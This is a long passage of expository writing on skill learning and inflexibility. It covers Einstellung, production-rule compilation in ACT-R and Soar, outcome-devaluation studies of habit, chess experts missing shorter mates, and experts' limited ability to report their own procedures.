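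ACT theory explains Einstellung in the same terms. Solving the set problems produces a rule whose condition is roughly "the goal is to measure out water with three jars" and whose action is B − A − 2C. A critical problem also meets this condition, so the rule fires. Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes later performance worse. According to ACT theory, skills transfer between tasks to the extent that the tasks share production rules, so practice does harm mainly when a shared rule is a poor choice for the new task. Einstellung is the standard example. The critical problems do not weaken the rule, because the long method solves them and is rewarded, and it first fails on the extinction problem.

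The utility equation alone does not explain Crooks and McNeil's results very well. If each success is worth 10 and *α* is 0.2, a rule that starts at zero reaches 6.7 after five set problems, 8.9 after ten, 9.9 after twenty and almost exactly 10 after forty. The second twenty problems should make hardly any difference, but failures on the extinction problem were more common after forty set problems than after twenty. With such small groups, the rise could be due to chance. A lower learning rate would also let the utility keep growing for longer.

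### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a rival model of the mind that Allen Newell and his colleagues developed, has a stricter way of turning reasoning into rules. When a program built in Soar has no rule that applies, or cannot choose between several, it creates a subgoal and reasons to a result. Soar then stores a new rule, called a chunk, that produces the same result in one step. To set the chunk's conditions, Soar traces back through the reasoning to find which features of the original situation the result depended on.

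*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, counts a chunk as correct only if it always produces the result that reasoning without it would have produced. Such a chunk would stop firing when the facts behind it changed. A chunk that lacks a necessary condition is overgeneral and can fire in situations where the reasoning would have produced a different result.

If a program recalls Ann's telephone number from long-term memory while working on the subgoal, Soar treats the number as part of the reasoning and leaves it out of the chunk's conditions. The manual warns that the chunk becomes wrong if such knowledge later changes. The programmer can prevent the omission by having the program recall the number before the subgoal begins, but then the program has to do so before every call for the chunk to fire.

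The manual discusses the same trade-off for programs that learn from instructions. A rule that worked only with the instruction in working memory would be useless, because the program would have to fetch the instruction every time. Compilation therefore gains part of its speed by removing the dependence that kept the rule correct. As a compromise, the manual recommends having the rule check features of the current situation that correspond to the recalled knowledge. A driver could check for a road sign, but Ben has nothing to check until a stranger answers.

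Chunks can also lose other kinds of reasons. A program might choose a route because it found no roadworks while reasoning. Soar has no general way to turn such an absence into a condition. By default it learns the chunk anyway, since banning such chunks would prevent all learning in some programs.

Reasons for preferring one option to another can also disappear. Kim and Rosenbloom explain that designers leave them out because rules that guide a search should affect only how efficiently the program finds a result, and because omitting them makes the learned rule more general. In a counterexample from the Soar manual, a program rates one method as the worst, and so tries it only when everything else has failed. If that method works, the chunk does not record that the other methods failed first, so the program may try that method first next time. Soar can include these preferences in a chunk,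 but the setting is off by default.

Chunking can generalize more broadly than people do, which is a drawback in a theory of human learning. In one arithmetic program, an older version of Soar learned 1,263 rules tied to particular digits, while a newer version needed only 8 general ones. Taatgen and Lee object that the learning mechanisms of Soar and ACT* could produce a single rule for adding any three numbers in one step, which people can't do even with extensive practice. ACT-R's narrow rule for 1, 2 and 3 is closer to what people learn.

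Soar's standard still helps describe what goes wrong in the water-jar experiments. A student who answers the extinction problem with B − A − 2C is using a procedure that lacks the condition that the result must equal the target. The formula satisfied that condition in every set problem, so nothing in her practice showed that it mattered.

### Rules or memories?

Practice might also work without creating any new rules. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed in his instance theory that people replace calculation with memory. A child who adds 4 and 3 by counting stores a memory of the problem and its answer each time. When the problem comes up again, the counting and all the stored memories race to produce an answer, and the child gives whichever arrives first.

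The more memories there are, the sooner the fastest one tends to be retrieved. Suppose that retrieving any one memory takes between zero and two seconds, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of *n* memories then takes 2/(*n* + 1) seconds on average. The average is one second with a single memory, half a second with three and a tenth of a second with nineteen. The gains are large at first and then shrink, as they do in human learning. ACT-R predicts curves of a similar shape, so learning curves alone do little to distinguish the two theories.

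Both theories also predict that Ben will sometimes dial Ann's old number. In Logan's theory, if he has 49 memories of the old number and one of the new, all equally quick, he would recall the old number first 49 times out of 50. That share would fall gradually as he made more calls to the new number. In ACT-R, one failed call can be enough to make the lookup rule the preferred one again. Counting people's slips after a change could help tell the theories apart, although either could be adjusted. Logan's theory could give recent memories an advantage, and ACT-R could use a lower learning rate.

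Transfer to new problems is better evidence, because a stored answer doesn't help with numbers the person has never seen. Luchins's students applied B − A − 2C to new quantities each time, so they must have learned something more general than answers. But they may have copied what they did with the last set of jars, in which case they were using an example and not yet a rule.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe three signs that people move from examples to rules. They stop mentioning examples when they think aloud, their knowledge becomes less tied to the details of the examples, and they become better at using it in one direction than in the other. The first sign is weak evidence, because someone who retrieves an example quickly might not mention it either. The third is stronger evidence. In the programming language LISP, the function *car* returns the first item in a list. Someone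 who knows this as a fact can use it to read or write programs. A production rule such as "if you need the first item, write *car*" helps only with writing. The memory of an example contains both the problem and the answer, so it should help in both directions, and instance theory does not readily explain why practice in one direction would help more in that direction.

The two theories are hard to tell apart when someone has practised a problem many times in exactly the same form. ACT-R's rule that 1, 2 and 3 make 6 works just like a remembered answer. The theories differ more when the problem changes. A person who has only stored answers has to calculate, because the new problem matches none of them. A rule with too few conditions still fires, which is how a student can apply the long method to jars for which it has never worked.

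## Does a practised action continue after its goal has lost its value?

Einstellung concerns people who still have their goal but follow a rule that no longer works, like the student pouring water, who still wants the right amount. The driver who has changed jobs no longer has the original goal, and neither does Ben if he falls out with Ann and then finds himself dialling her number.

### The test with rats

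In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson reported the outcome devaluation test, which checks whether a trained action continues after its result has become worthless. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, so that the rats came to avoid the pellets. Finally they let the rats press the lever again. In other versions, researchers devalue the food by letting the animals eat their fill of it.

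The lever delivers no pellets during the test. If it still delivered them, a rat could taste one and learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat can only know to press less by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing the lever brings pellets, and that the pellets are now bad.

Moderately trained rats press less for food they no longer want, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). After extensive training, rats keep pressing for the unwanted food, and researchers in this field define a habit as an action that continues in this way. However, rats that can choose between two responses during training stay sensitive to the food's loss of value even after long practice.

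### Stored and computed values

Stored estimates like those in Keramati and colleagues' model could produce this result. Suppose a rat has two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar water, and pressing either lever has a stored value of 1.0. An experimenter then reduces the value of the pellets to 0.

A rat that computes the value of pressing the pellet lever multiplies the chance of getting a pellet, which is 1, by the pellet's current value, which is 0. The result is 0, so the rat presses only the other lever. A rat that relies on stored values presses both levers equally, because being ill didn't change the value stored for the pellet lever. That value stays at 1.0 until the rat presses the lever again and experiences the result. If each attempt closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the experienced one, as in ACT-R's utility equation, the first worthless pellet lowers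 the stored value to 0.8, and the fourth brings it below 0.5.

Neither lever delivers anything during the test, so both stored values fall together, reaching 0.51 after three presses on each. Researchers therefore compare pressing for the devalued food with pressing for a food the animal still wants, and they keep the test short.

Stored values may not fully explain habits. An older theory holds that practice links a situation to a response, with no value attached. De Wit and colleagues also cite two studies that measured how much people relied on computed and on stored values in a separate decision task. Reliance on computed values predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, but reliance on stored values did not.

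### Does practice have the same effect on people?

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009) that a practised action does continue after its goal has lost its value. They asked 32 volunteers to fast for at least six hours and then press buttons in a brain scanner. One abstract image meant that a button could earn M&Ms, and another that a different button could earn corn chips. The volunteers pressed as often as they liked, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. Half did two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half did twelve sessions over three days.

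Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group kept pressing for it, although their pleasantness ratings for it had fallen just as far. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but each group had only about 15 people.

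De Wit and colleagues had been trying to produce the same effect since 2011, and reported five failures.

| What people worked for | How it lost its value | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | Researchers disconnected one electrode | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | Researchers removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | Some coins began to cost points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
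| M&Ms or corn chips | People ate their fill of one | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms or popcorn | People ate their fill of one | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

Longer training did not make people significantly less sensitive to the loss in any of these experiments. The noise experiment came closest (*p* = 0.062), but there the people with the most training adjusted about as well as those with the least. The last two experiments closely copied the one by Tricomi and colleagues, with more people and without the scanner. In each, the data were nearly four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did. People kept pressing for the unwanted food to some extent, but as much after one day of training as after three.

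In their copies of the experiment, De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a food. Tricomi and colleagues had given that instruction only on the first day of the original, so their three-day group had last heard it two days before the test, and their one-day group on the day of the test. Perhaps the three-day group had forgotten the instruction rather than formed a habit.

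Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty later joined Pool, Gera and colleagues in a much larger test. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022) reported results from 306 people in five samples at four laboratories, with the main analysis fixed in advance. No sample showed a significant effect of training duration. When the researchers added the earlier experiments of the same design, people's adjustment to the loss of value had an effect size of 0.54 after short training and 0.41 after long training. Habit theory predicts a difference in that direction, but this one could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

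### Had they stopped wanting the food?

Pool and colleagues suggested that most people might have formed a habit on the first day, leaving little for two more days of training to add. When they looked at individuals, 212 of the 306 had barely changed their pressing, 68% of those with short training and 71% of those with long training. They also found the expected effect of training among people who reported little anxiety and worry. This might explain the 2009 result, since anxious people tend to avoid experiments in scanners. But they had not planned either analysis.

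*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the food. Someone full of M&Ms may be happy to earn some for later. She may also press because she is bored or thinks the researchers want her to, and pressing for any of these reasons would not be a habit.

They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they announced that one of the two would now reduce the student's earnings. Again, longer training did not make students less sensitive. This time most students clearly adjusted, 31 of 55 after one day of training and 40 of 52 after three. That rise is hard to explain if practice was creating habits. The link with anxiety did not reappear, and it isn't needed to explain the scanner result, because another group had already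 repeated the experiment in a scanner and found no effect of training.

Students who still rated the devalued prize as fairly pleasant tended to adjust less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed Pool and colleagues' food data, but the correlation was only 0.20, so differences in reported liking account for a small part of the persistence. Another weakness of the money experiment is that telling people gold now costs them money encourages them to stop and think, which could hide a habit that would otherwise have appeared.

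Thinking of this kind may be why practice makes so little difference in the laboratory. A person can fail a devaluation test because her habit is strong or because she is bad at keeping her goals in mind, and the test doesn't separate the two. De Wit and colleagues suspect that it mostly measures the second. They point to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do worse than other people on such tests. The patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which result, not with better knowledge of which response went with which signal.

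The other standard test, contingency degradation, has worked no better with people. In this test, the reward keeps its value but responding now prevents it from arriving. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that it failed to detect habit induction in humans (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

Laboratory training may be too short and too unlike ordinary life to form habits. In one diary study, new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the task onto a phone app so that people could practise outside the laboratory, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. Other groups will need to repeat the study to show whether this result holds up better than the one from 2009. In a field experiment,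 people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but habit strength made no such difference in a meeting room. The researchers measured these habits by asking people about them, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition caused the effect.

### Habits that appear in a hurry

If people can usually override their habits by thinking, the habits should appear when there is no time to think. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019, in an experiment that *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarizes. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that the keys for two of the symbols had changed. To control how long people had to prepare, the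 researchers had them respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones and showed the symbol at an unpredictable moment before it.

When that time was short, the heavily practised group pressed the old keys more often, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds. Several teams have replicated the finding that old responses appear when people must hurry and mostly disappear when they have longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people switching between two learned sets of responses. Extra practice biased them towards the more practised set when they responded within about a second, and the bias had largely gone by two and a half seconds.

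This is good evidence that practice leaves behind responses that people can override but not erase. But it isn't evidence about what happens when a goal loses its value. Hardwick's participants wanted to press the right key throughout, and only the key that counted as right changed, so they resemble the driver facing a closed bridge more than the driver who has changed jobs.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations directly. Participants played a character called Sam, who could phone or cycle to various organizations to meet people or see nature. After six days and 1,440 trials, 28 participants learned that two of the organizations now needed the other response. Another 29 learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should stop responding to the organizations that offered it.

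With less than half a second to prepare, the first group chose correctly on 64% of the changed trials, compared with 89% of the unchanged ones, and a little more time removed much of the gap. The second group correctly held back about 83% of the time even with the least time to prepare, and did no better with more. After adjusting for a general tendency to hold back when rushed, Rafei and colleagues found slightly fewer slips with more time, but the change was far smaller than in the first group. It may be easier to stop a practised response than to replace it. The experiment can't show whether practice made the slips more common, because everyone had the same amount of training.

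The second group also shows that people can forget the facts behind an action as they practise it. Their score on a test of which organization offered what fell from 93% on the first day to 79% on the last, although they were responding almost perfectly. Those who scored lower on the last day tended to slip more, so some slips may have come from people who no longer remembered what their response was for.

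### When a means becomes an end

A hungry person who has learned to press a button for food might also come to enjoy pressing it. The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that changes like this explained most adult motives. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, so that the remaining connection between the two is "historical, not functional".

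His examples are mostly from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on hoarding when he is rich. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it. A student takes a course because it is compulsory and ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

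Behaviourists had another explanation, that familiar surroundings trigger old responses. An angler who has always fished in fine weather, for example, may feel like fishing whenever the sun comes out in the city. Allport accepted that this happens but thought it too passive to explain an interest, since people with a strong interest look for opportunities to pursue it and overcome obstacles.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, raised a harder objection. If practised means turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the most compelling, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport conceded the point and now held that only a skill still being learned has any driving force of its own. A learner driver is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic she does it to get somewhere. Art, science and craftsmanship can hold people's interest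 for life because nobody ever finishes mastering them.

This reply makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any lasting interest can count as unfinished. Allport's examples also don't show that the original motive was the only one. The sailor may have enjoyed the sea from his first voyage and kept enjoying it after his wages stopped mattering. Still, the revised theory makes the surprising prediction that as a compiled procedure becomes more automatic, a person should be less likely to want to do it for its own sake.

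Some of Allport's evidence shows only that actions persist. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often performed it after eating their fill, which need not mean that they had come to like it. A devaluation test can't distinguish desire from habit either, because a person who wants to press the button and one who presses it out of habit will both keep pressing when the food is worthless.

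Other changes to the situation could also distinguish them. If a researcher moved the button across the room, someone who pressed it only because an image appeared would probably stay in her seat, while someone who wanted to press it would get up. Changing the usual surroundings should also help tell them apart. Habit no longer led people to eat the stale popcorn when they were in a meeting room, whereas the banker misses the sea even while sitting in his bank. A third test is to give people time to think. Hardwick's participants needed about six tenths of a second to overcome their old responses, but the workman will still do the job properly after thinking about it all day.

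## Are experts trapped by familiar solutions, and do they notice?

Hardwick's participants could overcome a practised response if they had a little time to think. But chess players with unlimited time can still miss the best move when a familiar one is good enough, even though they believe they have looked for something better.

Luchins's students had practised for only a few minutes, so they were not experts. Chess players have years of experience, and ratings based on their results against one another measure their strength. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation of 200. A player three standard deviations above average has a rating of about 2100 and almost never loses to an average player.

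### A short mate behind a long one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. The smothered mate, a well-known sequence, took five moves. White gives up the queen so that the black piece capturing it blocks the king's last escape square, and then a knight delivers mate. A less familiar sequence took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win, set no time limit and had the players think aloud. They gave no practice problems, because strong players already know the smothered mate.

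Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a control position. It was identical except that a black bishop now guarded the square from which the knight had to give mate, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. A separate group of weaker players saw only the control position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Number | Found the short mate with both available | Found it in the control position |
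|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

All 23 players who had missed the short mate found it in the control position, so they were capable of finding it. With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. The groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in skill, and Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by that amount.

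This estimate is rough because the 13% for Class B represents one person, and the comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C rests on both groups scoring zero. A second experiment supports the estimate better. Another 36 experts had up to five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. In the four harder positions, the strongest group (Grand Masters and International Masters) succeeded 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47% on versions without the familiar solution.

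Stronger players resisted the familiar solution better in both experiments. In the first, each drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of finding the short mate by 3.67. The same analysis gives an average Grand Master only a 64% chance of finding it, so the six Grand Masters' perfect score may be partly luck. Some players below Candidate Master also tried the position with both mates, and all of them missed the short one. The familiar solution removed much of the experts' advantage over weaker players, but the experts still did at least as well.

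In the second experiment, the stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately, before the familiar one, and more likely to find it later if they had missed it at first. In the three harder positions where some players saw it immediately, the strongest group later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had first missed it, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

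ACT-R and Logan's theory of skill cannot easily explain why a less familiar move would come to mind first, because both predict that the more practised solution usually will. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that top players recognize patterns in finer detail, so a rare solution comes to mind when it fits the details. In terms of production rules, these players' rules have more conditions.

### Did they give up too soon?

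The water-jar experiments left open whether people choose not to look for a better method or look and fail to see it. All the chess players in the first experiment said they looked. Those who found the short mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds after noticing the smothered mate, and those who missed it gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. So the successful players had not simply searched longer.

Stopping early may still explain many of the failures. Candidate Masters later needed an average of 120 seconds to find the short mate in the control position, so 8 seconds was unlikely to be enough. They could have continued, but they already had a forced win and no sign that they had missed anything, so stopping would be understandable even though the researchers had asked for the shortest win.

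### Where the players looked

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of a new group of players, all Candidate Masters, to see what they did while they searched the same positions. Five of them saw the position with both mates, according to Bilalić and McLeod's (2014) magazine article of the same title.

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured what share of their time chess players spent looking at the squares crucial to only one of the two solutions. These were f7, g8 and g5 for the smothered mate, and b2, g7, h6 and h7 for the short mate (the letter gives a square's column and the number its row). The researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately, and divided the time in between into four equal parts so that they could combine data from players who took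 different amounts of time.

The players quickly found the smothered mate and said they were looking for a shorter one. But they kept looking at the smothered-mate squares, spent little time on the squares for the short mate, and never found it. At first, players who saw only the control position looked at both sets of squares about equally. They all found the short mate, and began to concentrate on its squares shortly before announcing it.

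When the researchers told the first group that the short mate had been there all along, one player insisted that it must be a different problem. "I would have noticed such a simple solution," he said. The players were probably truthful about what they were trying to do, but they didn't know that the smothered mate was still influencing where they looked. This is a milder failure of self-report than inventing a reason for one's behaviour.

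The familiar solution also slowed players on the next position. Players who had first worked on the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the control position, while equally skilled players who started with the control position took 37. Bilalić and colleagues think the smothered mate was still distracting the first group. Those players had also just searched an almost identical position and decided it contained no shorter mate, which might also have slowed them.

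### Does gaze show what a player is considering?

Chess players can think about a square without looking at it. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) reviews evidence that experts see more of a realistic position at a glance than novices do, and often look between pieces instead of directly at them. In their own experiment, Reingold and Sheridan had players search six small boards for a particular pattern. They hid the pieces on every board except the one a player was looking at, since experts could otherwise have examined the other boards out of the corner of their eye.

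This is a problem for the study of the two mates because most of the squares it compares are next to each other. Square g7 is beside f7, h7 is diagonal to g8, and h6 is diagonal to g5. A Candidate Master looking at g8 could probably see h7 too. The measure must still pick up something, because it changed in the control group before the players announced their answer. But that change doesn't show that looking at the right squares led them to the solution. They may have thought of the short mate first and then looked at the squares to check it.

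Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, made gaze easier to interpret by putting the familiar move in one corner of the board and the best move elsewhere. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without ratings) up to three minutes for each of twelve problems. Four of the problems seemed to offer a familiar checkmate, but Black's defenders prevented it. In one, the familiar move was good but not the best, and in the other three it was a blunder.

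When the familiar move was merely inferior, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at that move's corner of the board throughout. The other nine experts found a better move elsewhere and gradually spent less time looking at the corner.

Even with this design, total looking time could be misleading. The experts who found the better move returned to the corner often but briefly, and some later said they had been considering how their move would affect the pieces there. Sheridan and Reingold therefore recommend counting separate visits to a region as well as the total time spent on it. Interviews can also help, though players may misremember what they were thinking. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar move had not ruled out that it was checkmate, so they had misjudged that move as well as missing a better one.

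Bilalić and colleagues suspect that a similar bias in attention contributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that such a bias may also contribute when radiologists find one abnormality in an image and miss another, but they note that the causes of these misses are controversial.

### When the familiar move is a mistake

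Sheridan and Reingold's other three problems, in which the familiar move was a blunder, show a limit to the effect. No expert chose the blunder, and most novices avoided it too. Both groups gradually looked away from its corner of the board. The researchers suggest that seeing a move fail motivates players to search for another. However, the familiar move was merely inferior, rather than a blunder, in only one problem, so something else about that problem might explain part of the difference.

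Experts don't avoid every familiar mistake. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss. A quarter of the strongest group missed the best move, and only 13% of Candidate Masters found it. Players get no warning from a bad move unless they see why it is bad. A student with water jars can see at once that she has measured the wrong amount, but a chess player may have to look several moves ahead to see that her plan fails.

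A reason for rejecting a plan can also stop applying. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 specialists in a particular opening up to ten minutes for each of three positions. In the first, a standard plan was best. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square and the plan no longer worked, partly because a white knight could move over to oppose it. In the third, the bishop was still on that square but the knight was too far away, so the plan worked again.

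All 12 players solved the first two positions. Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third, and none of the other seven did. Most players mentioned the right plan but rejected it. They seem to have relied on a rule such as "if the bishop is there, avoid this plan", without checking whether the knight could still cause trouble. The Grand Masters who succeeded were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the plan and examined it in more detail.

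### When the rules change

Frensch and Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. According to Bilalić and colleagues, novices had more trouble with changes to how the game looked, while experts had more trouble with changes to its deep structure. The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) says the version that experts found harder to adapt to had a new bidding procedure.

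Compilation could explain this difference, since experts may run procedures that suit the old rules while novices are still thinking about the rules themselves. Wiley describes a similar result with accountants who read about a tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly.

Some of the evidence for such reversals has not replicated. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The proposed explanation was that they couldn't set aside the way of thinking that helps them carry drinks without spilling. But Bilalić and colleagues point out that in a more controlled replication, people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

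Knowledge can also get in the way when a task seems to call for it but doesn't. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 students puzzles in which they had to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three others. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles began with a word that suggested baseball, such as "plate", which might bring to mind "home plate". "Home" is the answer if the next two words are "broken" and "rest", but if they are "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so "home" seemed to work until the third was shown.

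The 12 students who knew more about baseball solved 15% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 40% for the other 12. Both groups solved half of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball, so the first group was not generally worse at the task. The first group gave wrong answers related to baseball on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the second, but that difference could be due to chance. Wiley put anyone who answered at least 15 of 45 baseball questions correctly in the high-knowledge group, and the highest score was 32, so these students were not baseball experts in any strict sense.

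Bilalić and colleagues object that studies like these test people outside their expertise. A bridge expert is not an expert in bridge with different rules, and knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert in word puzzles. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts are inflexible at their own work. But when people still use a procedure after the reasons for it no longer apply, the circumstances have often changed in just this way, and the expert may not realize that she is now outside her expertise. The bridge players and accountants are therefore closer to that situation than most of the chess players.

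### When more expertise helps

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that people can avoid inflexibility by gaining more expertise. Their results support this within chess, but they compared players who already differed in skill, so people who become Grand Masters may have been more flexible to begin with.

More expertise probably helps because it makes the better solution more familiar. In the easiest position of the second experiment, all 36 experts found the best move despite the familiar alternative, while fewer than half of the Class C players did. A player who has seen many exceptions to a pattern has a good chance of recognizing one in the few seconds before she settles on the usual move. Experience doesn't help in this way when the rules have just changed, for example when a new tax law abolishes a deduction that an accountant is used to claiming.

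Expertise therefore protects people best against exceptions they have met before and mistakes whose consequences they can foresee. It is more likely to hurt them when the rules change and their experience becomes misleading. At almost any level of skill, people can miss a better method when a familiar one still gives a good result, because they have little reason to keep looking.

Experts also underestimate this danger in others. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 experts both mates from the first experiment and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. The short mate probably looked obvious to them once they had seen it. Reviewers who already know the better answer may likewise misjudge how easily a colleague could miss it.

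## How well can skilled people report how and why they act?

One way to check whether an expert's method still suits the circumstances is to ask her to explain it, but her explanation can fail in three ways. A surgeon teaching a trainee to examine the bowel with a flexible camera may leave out a step that she always takes. When the trainee asks how she knows when to stop pushing, she may have no answer, or she may give a wrong answer that she believes. She may remember the missing step if someone asks the right question, but a wrong answer may keep anyone from asking further.

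The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides skilled action but that its holder cannot fully state. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, explain that the phrase covers people who perform a skill without being able to describe it, and people who make fine distinctions without being able to say what they are based on. The phrase doesn't specify whether nobody could put the knowledge into words or whether its holder just hasn't managed to yet.

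### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards the lead researcher went through the films with them in a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview about what an expert was deciding at each point. The researchers used the interviews to make checklists of steps and decisions, then counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

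| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions included how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

Sullivan and colleagues concluded that experts have "literally lost access" to what they leave out. Their method is evidence against at least the strong form of this claim, because the checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons. Between them, the surgeons could state the items when shown the film and asked. They may have left out some items for other reasons. The list of steps includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might think too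 obvious to mention, and some of the decisions arise only if the camera is hard to pass.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a more independent checklist. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway, and the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to help build the checklist. The teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the checklist had only five decisions. When they later described the procedure in an interview, they gave 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and another 11 when prompted. The remaining 15 may be knowledge that these surgeons couldn't state, or things that other surgeons do differently.

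The missing material seems useful to learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on such interviews had an effect size of 0.87. If scores were normally distributed, the average learner taught this way would score higher than about 80% of the comparison group. Part of the benefit may come from the extra care taken in designing such a course.

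### Running a factory without knowing the rule

Asking a better question doesn't always help. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simple simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. In one task, a person manages a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule that determines the output:

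*P*ₜ = 2 × *W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

Here *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, *W*ₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the previous output. Output can't go below 1,000 or above 12,000 tons, and on two thirds of turns the computer randomly shifts it up or down by 1,000 tons. The rule is short but hard to guess. Ignoring the random shifts, if output is 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers, output jumps to 12,000. If she keeps 900 workers on the next turn, it falls back to 6,000.

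Practice made people better at controlling the systems but not at answering questions about them, while instruction improved their answers but not their control. The people who controlled the systems best tended to give the worst answers. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people have two ways of learning, only one of which produces knowledge they can report.

Buchner and colleagues found a simpler explanation for why good managers answered questions poorly. A typical question describes a factory producing 6,000 tons and asks what would happen with 900 workers. Someone who has kept output close to 9,000 tons has rarely been in that situation, while a bad manager has been in many like it. When the researchers repeated the task, the better managers had met fewer different situations, and people who had met more of them answered more questions correctly. The 38 students in the first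 experiment also had some knowledge they could report, since they answered an average of 5 questions out of 12 correctly, when guessing would have given them about 3.

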